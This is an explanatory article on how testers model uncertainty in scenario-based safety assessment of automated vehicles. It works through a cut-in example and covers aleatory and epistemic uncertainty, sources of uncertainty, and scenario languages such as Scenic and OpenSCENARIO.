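# Modelling uncertainty in scenario-based safety assessment of autonomous systems

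## Scenarios, simulation and two kinds of uncertainty

An autonomous system senses its surroundings and acts in them without a person continuously controlling it. Driverless cars are the best-known example, and others include drones, unmanned ships and mobile robots. Before such a system is deployed, someone has to work out how safe it is. One way to do this is scenario-based safety assessment, in which testers describe situations the system could meet, run it through many versions of each, mostly in computer simulation, and use the results to estimate how often it would do harm. Every description leaves some things unknown, such as how close the next car will pull in or how much grip a wet bend will offer, and the estimate depends on how the testers handle these unknowns.

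Regulators now ask for this kind of evidence. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require manufacturers to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists simulation, track testing and real-world trials as ways to show this, and adds that the virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

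### Why testers do not simply count miles

The obvious alternative is to drive a long way and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the policy institute RAND, worked out how long a way. Their benchmark was the American road death rate of 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If F is the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the vehicle does no worse than the benchmark needs enough miles that a vehicle exactly as bad as the benchmark would have only a 5% chance of getting through them cleanly:

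n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years, even if no one died. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and some 400 years.

The arithmetic still holds, but by the end of June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost the distance needed in the lucky case. It had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. Injury crashes are common enough that driving alone can settle this comparison, as Kalra and Paddock had expected. They estimated that a few million miles would be enough for injuries if the vehicles drove perfectly.

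Miles driven cannot show that a system is safe before it is deployed. Waymo's miles came from cars already operating on public roads, and the company calls the figures retrospective and uses other methods to judge whether its system is ready. The figures also apply only to the places where the cars drove. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance, and the human benchmark covers only surface streets, so the comparison does not show how safely the system would handle a car cutting in on a motorway. Safety has to be assessed again for a new city or a rewritten braking program, and a small manufacturer has no comparable fleet.

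*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) assumes that proving safety by distance driven is not economically acceptable for highly automated vehicles. It proposes instead to vary the operating situations deliberately and document how each one came about. Most miles are uneventful and teach testers little, so it helps to construct difficult situations rather than wait for them.

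### One test from start to finish

In a cut-in scenario, a car changes lanes into the space just ahead of an automated vehicle. The *system under test* is the autonomous system, or the part of it, whose safety is being assessed. It could be the braking software alone, but in this example it is the whole vehicle. Its *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions its makers designed it to operate in, such as kinds of road, weather, time of day and range of speeds. The ODD determines which tests matter. For example, a motorway vehicle has to cope with cut-ins at speed, but its testers can ignore the layout of parking garages.

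A *scenario* describes how a situation unfolds over time, including the place, the conditions, the actors and what they do. Testers write scenarios at three levels of detail: descriptions in words for experts looking for hazards, ranges of numbers for engineers setting requirements, and exact values for simulators.

A *scenario category* is a qualitative type of scenario described in words, such as "another vehicle cuts in". Menzel and colleagues call this a "functional" scenario. A *logical scenario* turns the words into parameters and gives each one a range or a distribution. In their example, a car follows a truck round a motorway bend. The lanes become a lane width, the bend becomes a radius, and "follows" becomes two positions along the lane, with the truck's position greater than the car's. A *concrete scenario* fixes one value for every parameter, and only a concrete scenario can be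 run. Since a continuous range contains infinitely many values, one logical scenario yields infinitely many concrete ones, and someone has to choose which to run.

For the cut-in, the parameters are few. All the numbers in this example are invented; they are round figures chosen to keep the sums short. The other car pulls in at a gap of g metres and holds its speed. The automated vehicle is travelling faster and closes on it at v = 10 m/s. It takes t = 0.5 s to react, and in that time the gap shrinks by v·t = 5 m. Then it brakes at b = 6 m/s² and closes another v²/(2b) = 8.3 m before the two speeds match. So it avoids a collision if

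g ≥ v·t + v²/(2b) = 13.3 m

Fixing the gap at 20 m gives a concrete scenario, and its simulation run ends after about 2.2 seconds with 6.7 m left between the vehicles. With a gap of 12 m, the vehicle hits the other car while still closing at 4 m/s. To judge these outcomes, the tester needs pass/fail criteria. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), following an international standard, defines a *test case* as a scenario together with such criteria. If the criterion is "no contact", the run at 20 m passes and the run at 12 m fails.

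The simulator here is one line of algebra. A real simulator steps through time with models of the sensors, the vehicle, the other drivers and the weather. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) argue that results from such models count as evidence only when accompanied by validation of the models. They also want the test set to include ordinary scenarios, since testing only hard cases gives a poor picture of how the system performs across its ODD.

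Two verdicts say very little about safety, of course. The quantity of interest is the *collision probability*, the chance that a scenario of this category ends in a collision, and for that the tester needs to know how often each gap occurs. Suppose gaps follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with a mean of 25 m and a standard deviation of 5 m. The critical 13.3 m lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, and 1.0% of a normal distribution lies lower than that. About one cut-in in a hundred ends in a collision. (A real vehicle with that record would not last long on a motorway. The figure is large so that the arithmetic stays visible.)

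Op den Camp and de Gelder then calculate risk by multiplying the collision probability by the *exposure*, which is how often cut-ins happen per hour of driving, and by the severity of the resulting crashes, and summing over all the scenarios in the ODD. The result goes into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The new UN rules rely on such a document. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described the safety case in the draft rules as a set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence, with regulators auditing whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

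### What counts as uncertainty

Most of this field uses a definition of uncertainty that comes from outside it. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003), written for analysts who build models to advise governments, defines uncertainty as "any departure from the unachievable ideal of complete determinism". *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition for cyber-physical systems, which are machines, such as automated vehicles, in which software controls a physical process through feedback.

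This very broad definition covers more than a lack of information, and Walker and colleagues point out that new information can increase uncertainty. For example, a tester who starts filming cut-ins may find that motorcycles also cut in, at gaps no car driver would try. The tester now knows more but has good reason to be less sure of the 1.0%.

By the same definition, almost everything in the cut-in is uncertain. The closing speed, reaction time and braking all vary from case to case. The base version of the example fixes these three and varies only the gap, which is unrealistic but means that only one quantity changes at a time. Later versions let the fixed quantities vary, according to whether the uncertainty comes from the system, its communication links, the people around it or the physical environment.

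Walker and colleagues classify an uncertainty by where in the model it arises, by its depth (from a well-measured spread to not knowing that one does not know) and by its nature. They use "scenario" to mean a plausible future to which nobody can assign a probability, whereas in vehicle testing a logical scenario often comes with a probability distribution for each parameter.

### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

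The nature of an uncertainty matters most for the cut-in. *Aleatory* uncertainty is variation in the world itself, which more data describes better but does not remove. *Epistemic* uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more data or better models can reduce. *Ontological* uncertainty, ignorance of things the model does not contain at all, falls outside this pair. To help structural engineers remember the distinction, *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) describes aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer. In its example of wind on a building, the gusts are random, but the engineer knows their long-run statistics only from a limited record, so the description of the randomness is itself uncertain.

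The cut-in works the same way. Drivers pull in at all sorts of gaps, and they will go on doing so however many of them a researcher films. That spread is aleatory. The standard deviation of 5 m is a different matter, because somebody had to estimate it. Suppose the tester knows only that it lies somewhere between 4 m and 6 m. That doubt is epistemic, and it is expensive:

| Standard deviation of the gap | Cut-ins that end in a collision |
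|---|---|
| 4 m | 0.2% |
| 5 m | 1.0% |
| 6 m | 2.6% |

The mean gap is 25 m and the vehicle is identical in every row, yet the collision estimate in the bottom row is more than ten times that in the top row. Collisions come from the tail of the distribution, and a modest change in the distribution's width has a large effect on the tail.

If fifty recorded cut-ins gave a standard deviation of 5 m, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4.2 m to 6.2 m, which is roughly the uncertainty in the table. Five thousand cut-ins with the same standard deviation would narrow the interval to between 4.9 m and 5.1 m. The collision probability would then lie between 0.9% and 1.1%, if the mean is known and the distribution is normal. More recordings would narrow this range further, but it would stay around 1.0%. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) states the general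 rule that extra data may improve the estimated distribution, but the variability remains.

The distinction therefore affects what a manufacturer should do next. If the estimated collision probability ranges from 0.2% to 2.6%, the manufacturer should film more cut-ins. Once the estimate is a firm 1.0%, more filming would waste money and the vehicle has to change. For example, cutting its reaction time from 0.5 s to 0.3 s would reduce the critical gap to 11.3 m and the collision probability to 0.3%.

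Combining the two kinds of uncertainty in one figure can hide whether a vehicle meets a safety limit. A tester who thought 4 m and 6 m equally likely could average 0.2% and 2.6% and report 1.4%. That is a good prediction for the next cut-in, but it misleads as a finding about the vehicle, because the long-run rate is not 1.4% under either assumption. If the acceptable limit were 1%, the vehicle would pass comfortably in one case and fail badly in the other. Li and colleagues warn against this blending and say that engineers still do it, sometimes without noticing. Their worked example has the same form as the cut-in, with the strength of a structure in place of the gap and the load on it in place of the critical distance. The probability of failure is 0.27% if every mean and standard deviation is taken as known, but when those inputs are in doubt, there is a different probability for each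 set of values they might take.

The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) goes further and calls the distinction "a modeling decision about where to stop refining".

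Suppose half of all cut-ins happen in dense traffic, at gaps averaging 21 m, and half in light traffic, at gaps averaging 29 m, with a standard deviation of 3 m within each group. The pooled mean is 25 m and the pooled standard deviation 5 m, as before. But the collision probability is now about 0.5% in dense traffic and practically nil in light traffic, or 0.3% overall, compared with 1.0% under the single bell curve. Some of the apparent randomness came from not knowing the traffic density, and the single curve overestimated the share of cut-ins at very short gaps. Data on how hurried each driver was might explain part of the remaining 3 m standard deviation. At some point the analyst runs out of data or decides to stop, and treats the remaining variation as aleatory.

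## Sorting uncertainty by source: system, communication, human, environment

The unknowns in the cut-in have different sources. The gap depends on another driver, and the reaction time depends on the automated vehicle's sensors and software. Braking depends on both the brakes and the road. If the other car announces its lane change by radio, the reaction time may also depend on whether the message gets through. To estimate these more accurately, a team would have to film drivers, time the software, measure tyre grip and log radio messages.

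The *source* of an uncertainty is where it arises. *System* uncertainty arises inside the system under test, and includes sensor noise, objects that the perception software misses, the time the software takes to decide, worn brakes and broken parts. *Communication* uncertainty arises when the system exchanges data with something outside it, such as another vehicle, a traffic light or a control room, because messages can arrive late, get lost or carry wrong content. *Human* uncertainty comes from the behaviour of other drivers, pedestrians, passengers and remote operators. *Environment* uncertainty comes from the physical surroundings, such as rain, glare, wind, road surface and fallen objects.

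These four headings are a practical grouping, not an established taxonomy, and none of the published schemes compared below uses exactly this division. The closest is in a literature review, *Uncertainty handling in cyber–physical systems* (2023). According to Mäkelburg and colleagues, the review divides the causes of uncertainty into human behaviour, natural processes and technological processes. It also lists four places where engineers can apply tools against uncertainty: physical units, networks, external entities such as people, and the physical environment. These correspond closely to the four headings, but they are places to handle uncertainty rather than causes of it. Under the review's three causes, a software mistake and a lost radio message would both count as technological. A vehicle tester has good reason to separate them, since a manufacturer can change its own software but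 not the mobile network.

### Source and kind are separate questions

The source of an uncertainty does not determine whether it is aleatory, epistemic or ontological. Mäkelburg and colleagues class noise in an automated vehicle's camera image as aleatory and mistakes by its object-recognition software as epistemic, although both arise in the system. *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (2026), which extends a system design language, records the source of an uncertainty and its aleatory or epistemic nature in separate fields.

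Each combination of source and kind can occur:

| Source | Aleatory | Epistemic | Ontological |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Noise in each radar reading of the gap | Average reaction time of new software after only twenty test runs | Two software functions that block each other in a way nobody has considered |
| Communication | Delay of each radio message | Share of messages lost in a tunnel where nobody has measured it | A type of roadside message that the test model does not contain |
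| Human | Gap that each driver chooses | Standard deviation of those gaps, estimated from fifty cut-ins | Drivers who cut in on purpose to watch the automated vehicle brake |
| Environment | Grip from one wet bend to the next | Average grip of a new road surface | An object on the road that fits none of the perception software's classes |

The last column lists things that a test model could omit without its makers noticing. None of them can be a pure example of ontological uncertainty, because an uncertainty stops being ontological for anyone who has written it down.

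### Uncertainty about what the model leaves out

Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, explain ontological uncertainty with an imaginary universe of two planets. By recording the planets' positions, an observer can estimate how likely each one is to be in a given region, and the estimates improve with every record. Then the planets move in a way that contradicts the model, because there is a third planet. More records cannot fix a two-planet model, so the observer has to add the missing planet. Gansch and Adee suggest surprise as a rough test for this kind of uncertainty, but concede that its boundary with epistemic uncertainty is blurred.

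Their worked example is a camera system whose developers expect it to meet only cars and pedestrians. Gansch and Adee assume that 60% of the objects are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are other, unknown objects. The software labels cars and pedestrians correctly 90% of the time. A further 5% goes into a "car/pedestrian" entry, which represents the developers' doubt about how well the software performs. When the object is unknown, the software reports neither a car nor a pedestrian 70% of the time. On these figures, nearly two-thirds of the "neither" reports come from unknown objects. (The published probabilities for unknown objects add up to only 0.9, but the missing 0.1 makes little difference here.) Collecting these reports is therefore a good way to find out what the model lacks. The 10% is an assumption, though, because the method includes unknown objects in the calculation but cannot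 estimate how common they are.

Gansch and Adee sort the remedies into four strategies, adapted from an older classification of ways to deal with faults:

- Prevention avoids the uncertainty, for example by narrowing the ODD. The maker of the vehicle in the cut-in example could keep it off motorways.
- Removal reduces the uncertainty through analysis during development or observation after release. Filming more cut-ins belongs here.
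- Tolerance keeps the system safe despite the uncertainty, for example through overlapping sensors with different weaknesses.
- Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty remains, so that the manufacturer can decide whether to release the vehicle.

Gansch and Adee recommend prevention first, since it makes the other measures unnecessary. The choice also depends on the kind of uncertainty. Better data on known objects reduces epistemic uncertainty, but ontological uncertainty requires re-examining the vehicle's surroundings and extending the model. They doubt that tolerance helps much against ontological uncertainty, because designers can build in only what they know, and they prefer observation in the field. This seems too pessimistic, since a vehicle that brakes for any solid object in its path does not need to identify it. Gansch and Adee also call tolerance necessary for unforeseen scenarios.

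### Starting from the person who is uncertain

In the U-Model (Zhang, Selic and colleagues, *Understanding Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2016), uncertainty is instead a "belief agent's" lack of confidence. The agent, which can be a person, a group or a computer system, makes a "belief statement", supports it with evidence, and lists the "indeterminacy sources" that prevent full confidence. In the cut-in example, the tester is the agent, "1.0% of cut-ins end in a collision" is the statement, and the fifty recorded cut-ins are the evidence. The indeterminacy sources include the free choice of other drivers and the small number of recordings.

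The U-Model attaches two further labels to each source. The first gives the reason for the indeterminacy: the information is too coarse, some of it is missing, the phenomenon itself is non-deterministic, or the case is mixed or unclassified. The second records whether the agent is aware of the source. A source the agent does not know about is an "unknown unknown", which is close to ontological uncertainty. Agents can base statements only on sources they know about, so a source can be labelled as unknown only by someone else or in hindsight.

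Zhang and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a videoconferencing system that successfully dials another system 70% of the time. They base this figure on a hundred test cases and attribute the uncertainty to users who enter an incomplete name or number. They then also use the 70% to measure the uncertainty from that source. But the figure reflects every failed call, whatever the cause, and they mention that success may also depend on a network gateway with its own failure rate. It is easy to attribute a total to only one of its causes, and the mistake matters more when the total is a collision rate.

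The U-Model also records the level of an uncertainty, which can be the application, the infrastructure beneath it, or the interaction between them. Level is separate from source, so the careless user in the videoconferencing example is a human source at the application level.

The Object Management Group included parts of the U-Model in its industry standard, *Precise Semantics for Uncertainty Modeling (PSUM)* (2024), which modelling languages such as the SysML extension draw on. Mäkelburg and colleagues base their own unified model on PSUM because they found the existing vocabulary inconsistent. For the *location* of an uncertainty alone, the literature they reviewed contained nine definitions under five names. They distinguish location, the part of a system where someone observes the uncertainty, from source, where it originates. One source can affect several locations, and several sources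 can affect one.

In Mäkelburg and colleagues' 2025 text, human involvement is one of the external factors under "environment", while in the 2026 journal version, "human in the loop" is a separate source of uncertainty. Neither choice is wrong, but separating people from the environment suits traffic tests better because pedestrians, unlike rain, can react to the vehicle.

*UncerTax*, a taxonomy from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula for robots that adapt to changing conditions, uses different categories: environmental, task, interaction and mission uncertainty. It gives unclear goals as an example of task uncertainty. Unclear goals do not fit under system, communication, human or environment, because these four sources cover what can vary within a scenario. The four sources also leave out doubt about whether the testers have chosen the right scenarios and simulated them faithfully.

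### What researchers study most

Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, surveyed 186 studies from 2015 to 2026 and sorted the uncertainties into sixteen categories, with a study able to count in more than one. The most common category, in 89 studies, was uncertainty about safety and specifications, meaning doubt about whether a system meets its requirements. Environmental uncertainty and model uncertainty followed with 53 each. Communication and timing appeared in 40, deliberate attacks in 39 and human interaction in 21. Scenario uncertainty, by which they mean doubt about which scenarios to test and whether the set covers the rare, critical ones, came last with 12 studies (6.5%), four of which concerned autonomous driving.

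The small number does not show that vehicle testers neglect the problem, because the survey kept only papers from selected journals and conferences. These were mostly in software engineering and included no specialist publications on road vehicles, and 72 of the 186 papers came from a single journal on industrial informatics. The survey's main database query also required some form of the word "layer". Researchers who study scenarios directly do consider their uncertainty. *Literature Review to Collect Conceptual Variables of Scenario Methods* (Baek, Cho and colleagues, 2022) inspected 100 publications, and its list of things a scenario can describe includes uncertainty and its source.

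The sixteen categories mix sources of uncertainty with kinds of uncertainty, so "environmental" and "aleatory" are separate entries even though a gust of wind is both. Khan and colleagues also counted the studies by cause. The environment and physical processes account for 108 studies, sensing and data for 66, communication and infrastructure for 61, and people for 44. The figure for people is more than twice the number of studies in the human interaction category, partly because human behaviour also feeds into other categories, such as uncertainty about decisions.

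### The four sources in European law

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets rules for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it defines three types of traffic scenario. *Nominal* scenarios are foreseeable, non-critical situations within the ODD. *Critical* scenarios involve very unlikely events or shortcomings in operation, and lead to an emergency response. They cover environmental conditions (such as heavy rain or low sun that blinds a camera), human factors, connectivity and miscommunication, as well as traffic conditions. *Failure* scenarios involve the breakdown of driving system or vehicle components.

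The critical scenarios thus cover human, environment and communication uncertainty, while broken components are defined separately. The article does not define "miscommunication", which could mean a garbled radio message or a pedestrian misreading what the vehicle is about to do.

System uncertainty can concern either functional or operational safety. The European Commission defines *functional safety* as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions, and *operational safety* as the absence of unreasonable risk when nothing has malfunctioned, from hazards such as missed detections, fog and foreseeable mistakes by road users. A camera with a dead sensor affects functional safety, while a working camera that fails to detect a pedestrian affects operational safety. A tester who classifies both as system uncertainty needs to record which one they mean, because the evidence differs. Component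 tests can provide failure rates for parts, but a working camera's missed detections depend on the scene in front of it.

### What a classification is for

*Uncertainty in Coupled Models of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Acosta, Hahner and colleagues, 2022) describes four steps in which engineers notice an uncertainty, classify it, trace its effects through their models of the system, and use its class to choose a remedy. Engineers can run many random simulations if they know the probabilities, or calculate the best and worst outcomes if they know only a range.

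*Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 2*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, also recommends using a classification as a checklist to find uncertainties that developers could easily overlook. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that this works. They applied the U-Model to two industrial projects, an automated warehouse and a sports application, and found on average 61.5% more uncertainties than the original specifications contained. But they were testing their own scheme and revising it along the way, and they had no comparison with a team that simply reread the specifications, so some of the gain may have come from looking a second time.

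Giving an uncertainty two labels on a checklist is harmless, and may help if it brings two teams to the same issue. It causes problems when the labels are used to divide up the numbers or the work.

Take a camera that misses a pedestrian in the rain. The rain belongs to the environment and the miss happens in the system, so both labels seem right. Suppose it rains 10% of the time, and the camera misses 1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 10% in rain. The overall miss rate is

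0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

If the software team reports 1.9% as the system's error and the weather team then adds an allowance for rain (0.1 × 9% = 0.9%), the estimate rises to 2.8% because rain is counted twice. The effect of rain can also be left out. If the software team tests only in dry weather and the weather team only records how often it rains, the estimate is 1%, because neither team has measured the camera in rain. Labelling quantities instead of events prevents both errors. How often it rains is an environment quantity, and how often the camera misses pedestrians in a given amount of rain is a system quantity, so each has one label and one team responsible for it.

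A remote operator who answers late over a slow connection poses the same problem. Under the EU regulation, such an operator may not drive the vehicle but can, for example, approve a manoeuvre while it is stationary. If the request takes 1 second to arrive, the operator takes 4 seconds to respond, and the answer takes 1 second to return, the vehicle's log shows a delay of 6 seconds. A tester who treats all 6 seconds as the operator's response time and then simulates the connection as well will count the connection delay twice and get 8 seconds. Recording timestamps at both ends would separate the two delays and show whether the company needs a faster connection or more operators. The delays may still not be independent, since a poor video picture can slow the operator down.

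A hacked message is harder to classify because it enters through the communication link but a person sent it. A tester who classes it as communication uncertainty may model it like a lost message, with a rate taken from past records. But attackers choose their moment and repeat what works, which is why Khan and colleagues separate attacks from accidental faults. An attacker could send a false message just as a car cuts in at 12 m, even if that combination is rare in ordinary traffic. Classing the message as human uncertainty doesn't help if the tester then describes attackers with the same sort of distribution as ordinary drivers. It is better to use the four sources only for events without hostile intent, and to mark attacks separately wherever they enter. For instance, someone who alters a road sign to fool a camera is attacking through the environment.

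## Writing uncertainty into a scenario specification

A team has to write each uncertain quantity into the scenario in a form that a simulator can use, and that form limits what the team can conclude from the runs. "The gap is between 10 m and 40 m" and "the gap is normally distributed with a mean of 25 m" may describe the same cut-ins, but only the second lets the team estimate a collision probability.

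### From an open choice to an uncertain distribution

The weakest form is an *open choice*, which leaves the value free and suits behaviour with many acceptable versions. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications*, test a team of rovers salvaging goods from a hazardous area. Each rover gets a start and a destination but no route, because nobody knows the best one. The test passes if enough rovers arrive by one deadline and enough return with goods by another. Temporal logic formulas, which state what must hold over time, define acceptable behaviour without listing every version of it. A pass shows that the team can complete the mission, but not how often it would.

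An *interval* adds a lower and an upper limit, and a *set* lists the allowed values. A *probability distribution* also fixes how often each value occurs. The strongest of the four forms for honest reporting is a distribution whose own parameters are uncertain, because it keeps the tester's doubt visible. For the gap in the cut-in, the four forms lead to these conclusions:

| Form | What the specification allows | What the tester can conclude |
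|---|---|---|
| Open choice | Any gap | If a run ends in a collision, collisions can happen |
| Interval | 10 m to 40 m | Collisions happen at gaps from 10 m to 13.3 m, at an unknown rate |
| Distribution | Normal, mean 25 m, standard deviation 5 m | 1.0% of cut-ins end in a collision |
| Distribution with an uncertain parameter | The same, but with a standard deviation of 4 m to 6 m | Between 0.2% and 2.6% of cut-ins end in a collision |

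An interval can still support a strong conclusion. If cut-ins in the ODD never happened at less than 15 m, the vehicle would avoid a collision in all of them, however often each distance occurred. The tester would have to know that the 15 m limit is real and check the whole interval. One line of algebra is enough to check it for the cut-in, but a few hundred runs of a complex simulator could miss a failure between two tested values.

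*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* pairs distributions with aleatory uncertainty, and intervals and expert judgement with epistemic uncertainty. The last row of the table follows this advice, with a distribution for the drivers' choices and an interval for what the tester does not know about them. *Uncertainty Annotations for Holistic Test Description of Cyber-physical Energy Systems* (2025) presents a spreadsheet for testing energy systems in which testers must record the type of uncertainty and its representation for every parameter. For example, the voltage of the external power grid varies both seasonally and at random, so the spreadsheet classes its uncertainty as both epistemic and aleatory and represents it with a distribution.

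### Why an interval is not a uniform distribution

A simulator needs actual numbers, but drawing them uniformly from an interval assumes that all values between the limits are equally likely. For gaps between 10 m and 40 m, this assumption makes the share of runs that end in a collision 3.3/30, or 11%, compared with 1.0% under the bell curve.

The 11% depends on limits that the tester may have chosen for convenience. Raising the upper limit to 70 m adds only harmless cut-ins and no information about short gaps, but it halves the figure to 5.6%. The conclusion from the interval stays the same, since collisions still happen at gaps from 10 m to 13.3 m.

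The figure also depends on which quantity the tester specifies. Each gap requires braking, from 1.4 m/s² at 40 m to 10 m/s² at 10 m, and the vehicle collides if the required braking exceeds the 6 m/s² it can deliver. A tester could therefore specify the required braking instead of the gap. As intervals, the two specifications are equivalent because they allow the same cut-ins. But with a uniform distribution over the required braking, 47% of the cut-ins end in a collision.

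Uniform sampling is a reasonable way to spread test runs over an interval, but the share of failed runs is not a collision probability.

### Scenic

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, present a programming language built around distributions. A Scenic program can assign random values to its variables, and the program as a whole defines a distribution over scenes and behaviours. A *scene* is an arrangement of objects at one moment, and a *behaviour* is a rule for what a road user does from then on. The cut-in fits into a few lines:

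```
param map = localPath('motorway.xodr')
model scenic.domains.driving.model

gap = Normal(25, 5)

ego = new Car with speed 30
other = new Car ahead of ego by gap,
    with speed 20,
    with behavior FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=20)

require gap > 0
```

The first two lines load a road map and a library of vehicles and behaviours. `ego` is the vehicle whose point of view the scene is built from, here the system under test. The other car starts a random distance ahead of it and drives 10 m/s slower. To keep the program short, the scene begins just after the other car has pulled in. A fuller version could start the other car in the next lane and use `LaneChangeBehavior()`, which is listed in *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a study of language models that write Scenic programs.

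The program is a logical scenario. Each time Scenic *samples* the program, it draws a gap and a random place on the road, then passes the resulting scene to the simulator as a concrete scenario. The program contains no braking rule for `ego` because the driving software under test supplies it. *VAST* (Ito and Azumi, 2026) uses this arrangement to test Autoware, an open-source driving system. Its Scenic programs give the vehicle a start and a goal, and Autoware makes all the decisions in between.

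The last line is a *hard constraint*, which every scene must satisfy. It excludes negative gaps, which are meaningless but have a small probability under a bell curve. Scenic enforces such constraints by rejection sampling: it throws away any scene that breaks one and draws again. If the tester wrote `require gap < 13.3` to see only collisions, Scenic would need about a hundred draws for each scene it kept. That is usually practical because Scenic makes these draws before the simulation starts. Fremont and colleagues needed at most several hundred draws for the scenarios they considered reasonable, which took a few seconds. Constraints on the whole run, such as "the two cars never touch a lane marking", take more computation because a violation may appear only after much of the run has been simulated.

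A *soft constraint* has a probability attached. With `require[0.8] gap < 15`, Scenic enforces the condition in 80% of scenes, and it may also hold by chance in the others. In the cut-in, only 2.3% of gaps are naturally that short, and 43% of those end in a collision. The soft constraint would raise the share of collisions from 1.0% to about 35%. This helps a tester find failures, but the 35% depends on the constraint as much as on the vehicle. Ito and Azumi saw a similar shift at a blind junction. When they placed cars anywhere on the approach and released them at random times, 10 of 25 runs produced a dangerously close encounter. The number rose to 20 of 25 when they placed the cars near the junction and released them as the automated vehicle arrived.

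Constraints can also change a distribution unintentionally. By default, Scenic requires all objects to fit inside the map without overlapping. Suppose the map is a straight road 100 m long, each car is 5 m long, and the automated vehicle starts at a random point. A long gap then often places the other car beyond the end of the road, and Scenic discards the scene, so short gaps become more common than the bell curve implies. The collision probability rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, even though the line that defines the gap is unchanged.

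`Range(10, 40)` draws uniformly, so it is not an interval in the sense above. Scenic provides intervals through *external parameters*, which need no distribution because a separate tool picks their values. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a benchmark of driving scenarios. One program sets ranges for the other car's speed (7 to 10) and the braking force of the vehicle under test (0.5 to 1.0). A search tool called VerifAI can then look for combinations of these values that cause a failure. The search shows which values are dangerous, but the share of failures among its runs does not estimate a failure rate.

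A distribution with an uncertain parameter is also easy to write, as `Normal(25, Range(4, 6))`. But Scenic then draws a new standard deviation for every scene, so the tester sees only the average collision rate of 1.1%, not how the rate varies from 0.2% to 2.6% with the standard deviation. To see that range, the tester has to run a separate batch of scenes for each fixed value of the standard deviation.

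Behaviours can also contain random choices, and the results depend on when the program makes them. In one example by Fremont and colleagues, a driver brakes for pedestrians. Scenic draws the driver's reaction distance once per run, between 4 m and 7 m, but redraws the braking strength at every time step. The small variations in braking largely cancel out over a stop, whereas a late reaction affects the whole encounter. If a tester redraws a driver's lasting traits at every step, the simulated drivers end up nearly identical.

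Scenic handles human and environment uncertainty well, since programs can put distributions on drivers' behaviour, the weather and the time of day. It can express system uncertainty only through parameters that the simulator exposes, such as a vehicle's mass or braking force. It has no built-in constructs for communication. In Ito and Azumi's tests, roadside sensors could send the vehicle the positions of cars hidden behind buildings, and a switch outside the Scenic program turned this service on or off. With the service on, collisions fell from 78% to 40% of runs. But the positions were exact values from the simulator and always arrived on time, so the comparison does not include any uncertainty about the link itself.

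Testers can also use such programs to search recorded driving. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) uses Scenic as a query language and treats a random behaviour as the set of actions possible at each moment, ignoring their probabilities. This is enough to find recorded cut-ins. The tester could then measure the gaps in those cut-ins and replace the assumed normal distribution with one fitted to the data.

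### OpenSCENARIO

Ito and Azumi call OpenSCENARIO the industry standard for describing driving scenarios. ASAM (2026), the standards body behind it, maintains it in two formats. The XML format is for precise, predictable scenarios, while the DSL (domain-specific language) describes families of scenarios from which tools generate tests on a large scale. Both received new versions in 2026.

A scenario file in the XML format gives every parameter a single value. ASAM's *Parameter value distribution file* defines a second file that can vary these values by listing them, stepping through a range, or drawing them from a histogram or a normal, log-normal, uniform or Poisson distribution. The tester can also set the random seed and the number of runs. Ito and Azumi describe the XML branch of the standard as specialised for deterministic scenarios, which is true of the scenario file alone but not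 when it is combined with a distribution file.

The XML format is weak at representing dependence between parameters, because each built-in probability distribution covers one parameter independently of the others. Suppose that, in the earlier version of the cut-in where gaps average 21 m in dense traffic and 29 m in light traffic (standard deviation 3 m), the automated vehicle closes on the other car at 8 m/s in dense traffic and 12 m/s in light traffic. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of 9.3 m in dense traffic and 18 m in light traffic, so the collision probability is about 0.01%. If the tester specifies gap and speed as independent distributions, the simulator sometimes combines light-traffic speeds with dense-traffic gaps, and the calculated collision probability rises to 4.0%.

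The XML format can vary parameters jointly only as a list of complete value sets. A tester could draw a few thousand matching pairs of gap and speed beforehand and put them in such a list. In Scenic, two lines are enough:

```
v = Uniform(8, 12)
gap = Normal(5 + 2 * v, 3)
```

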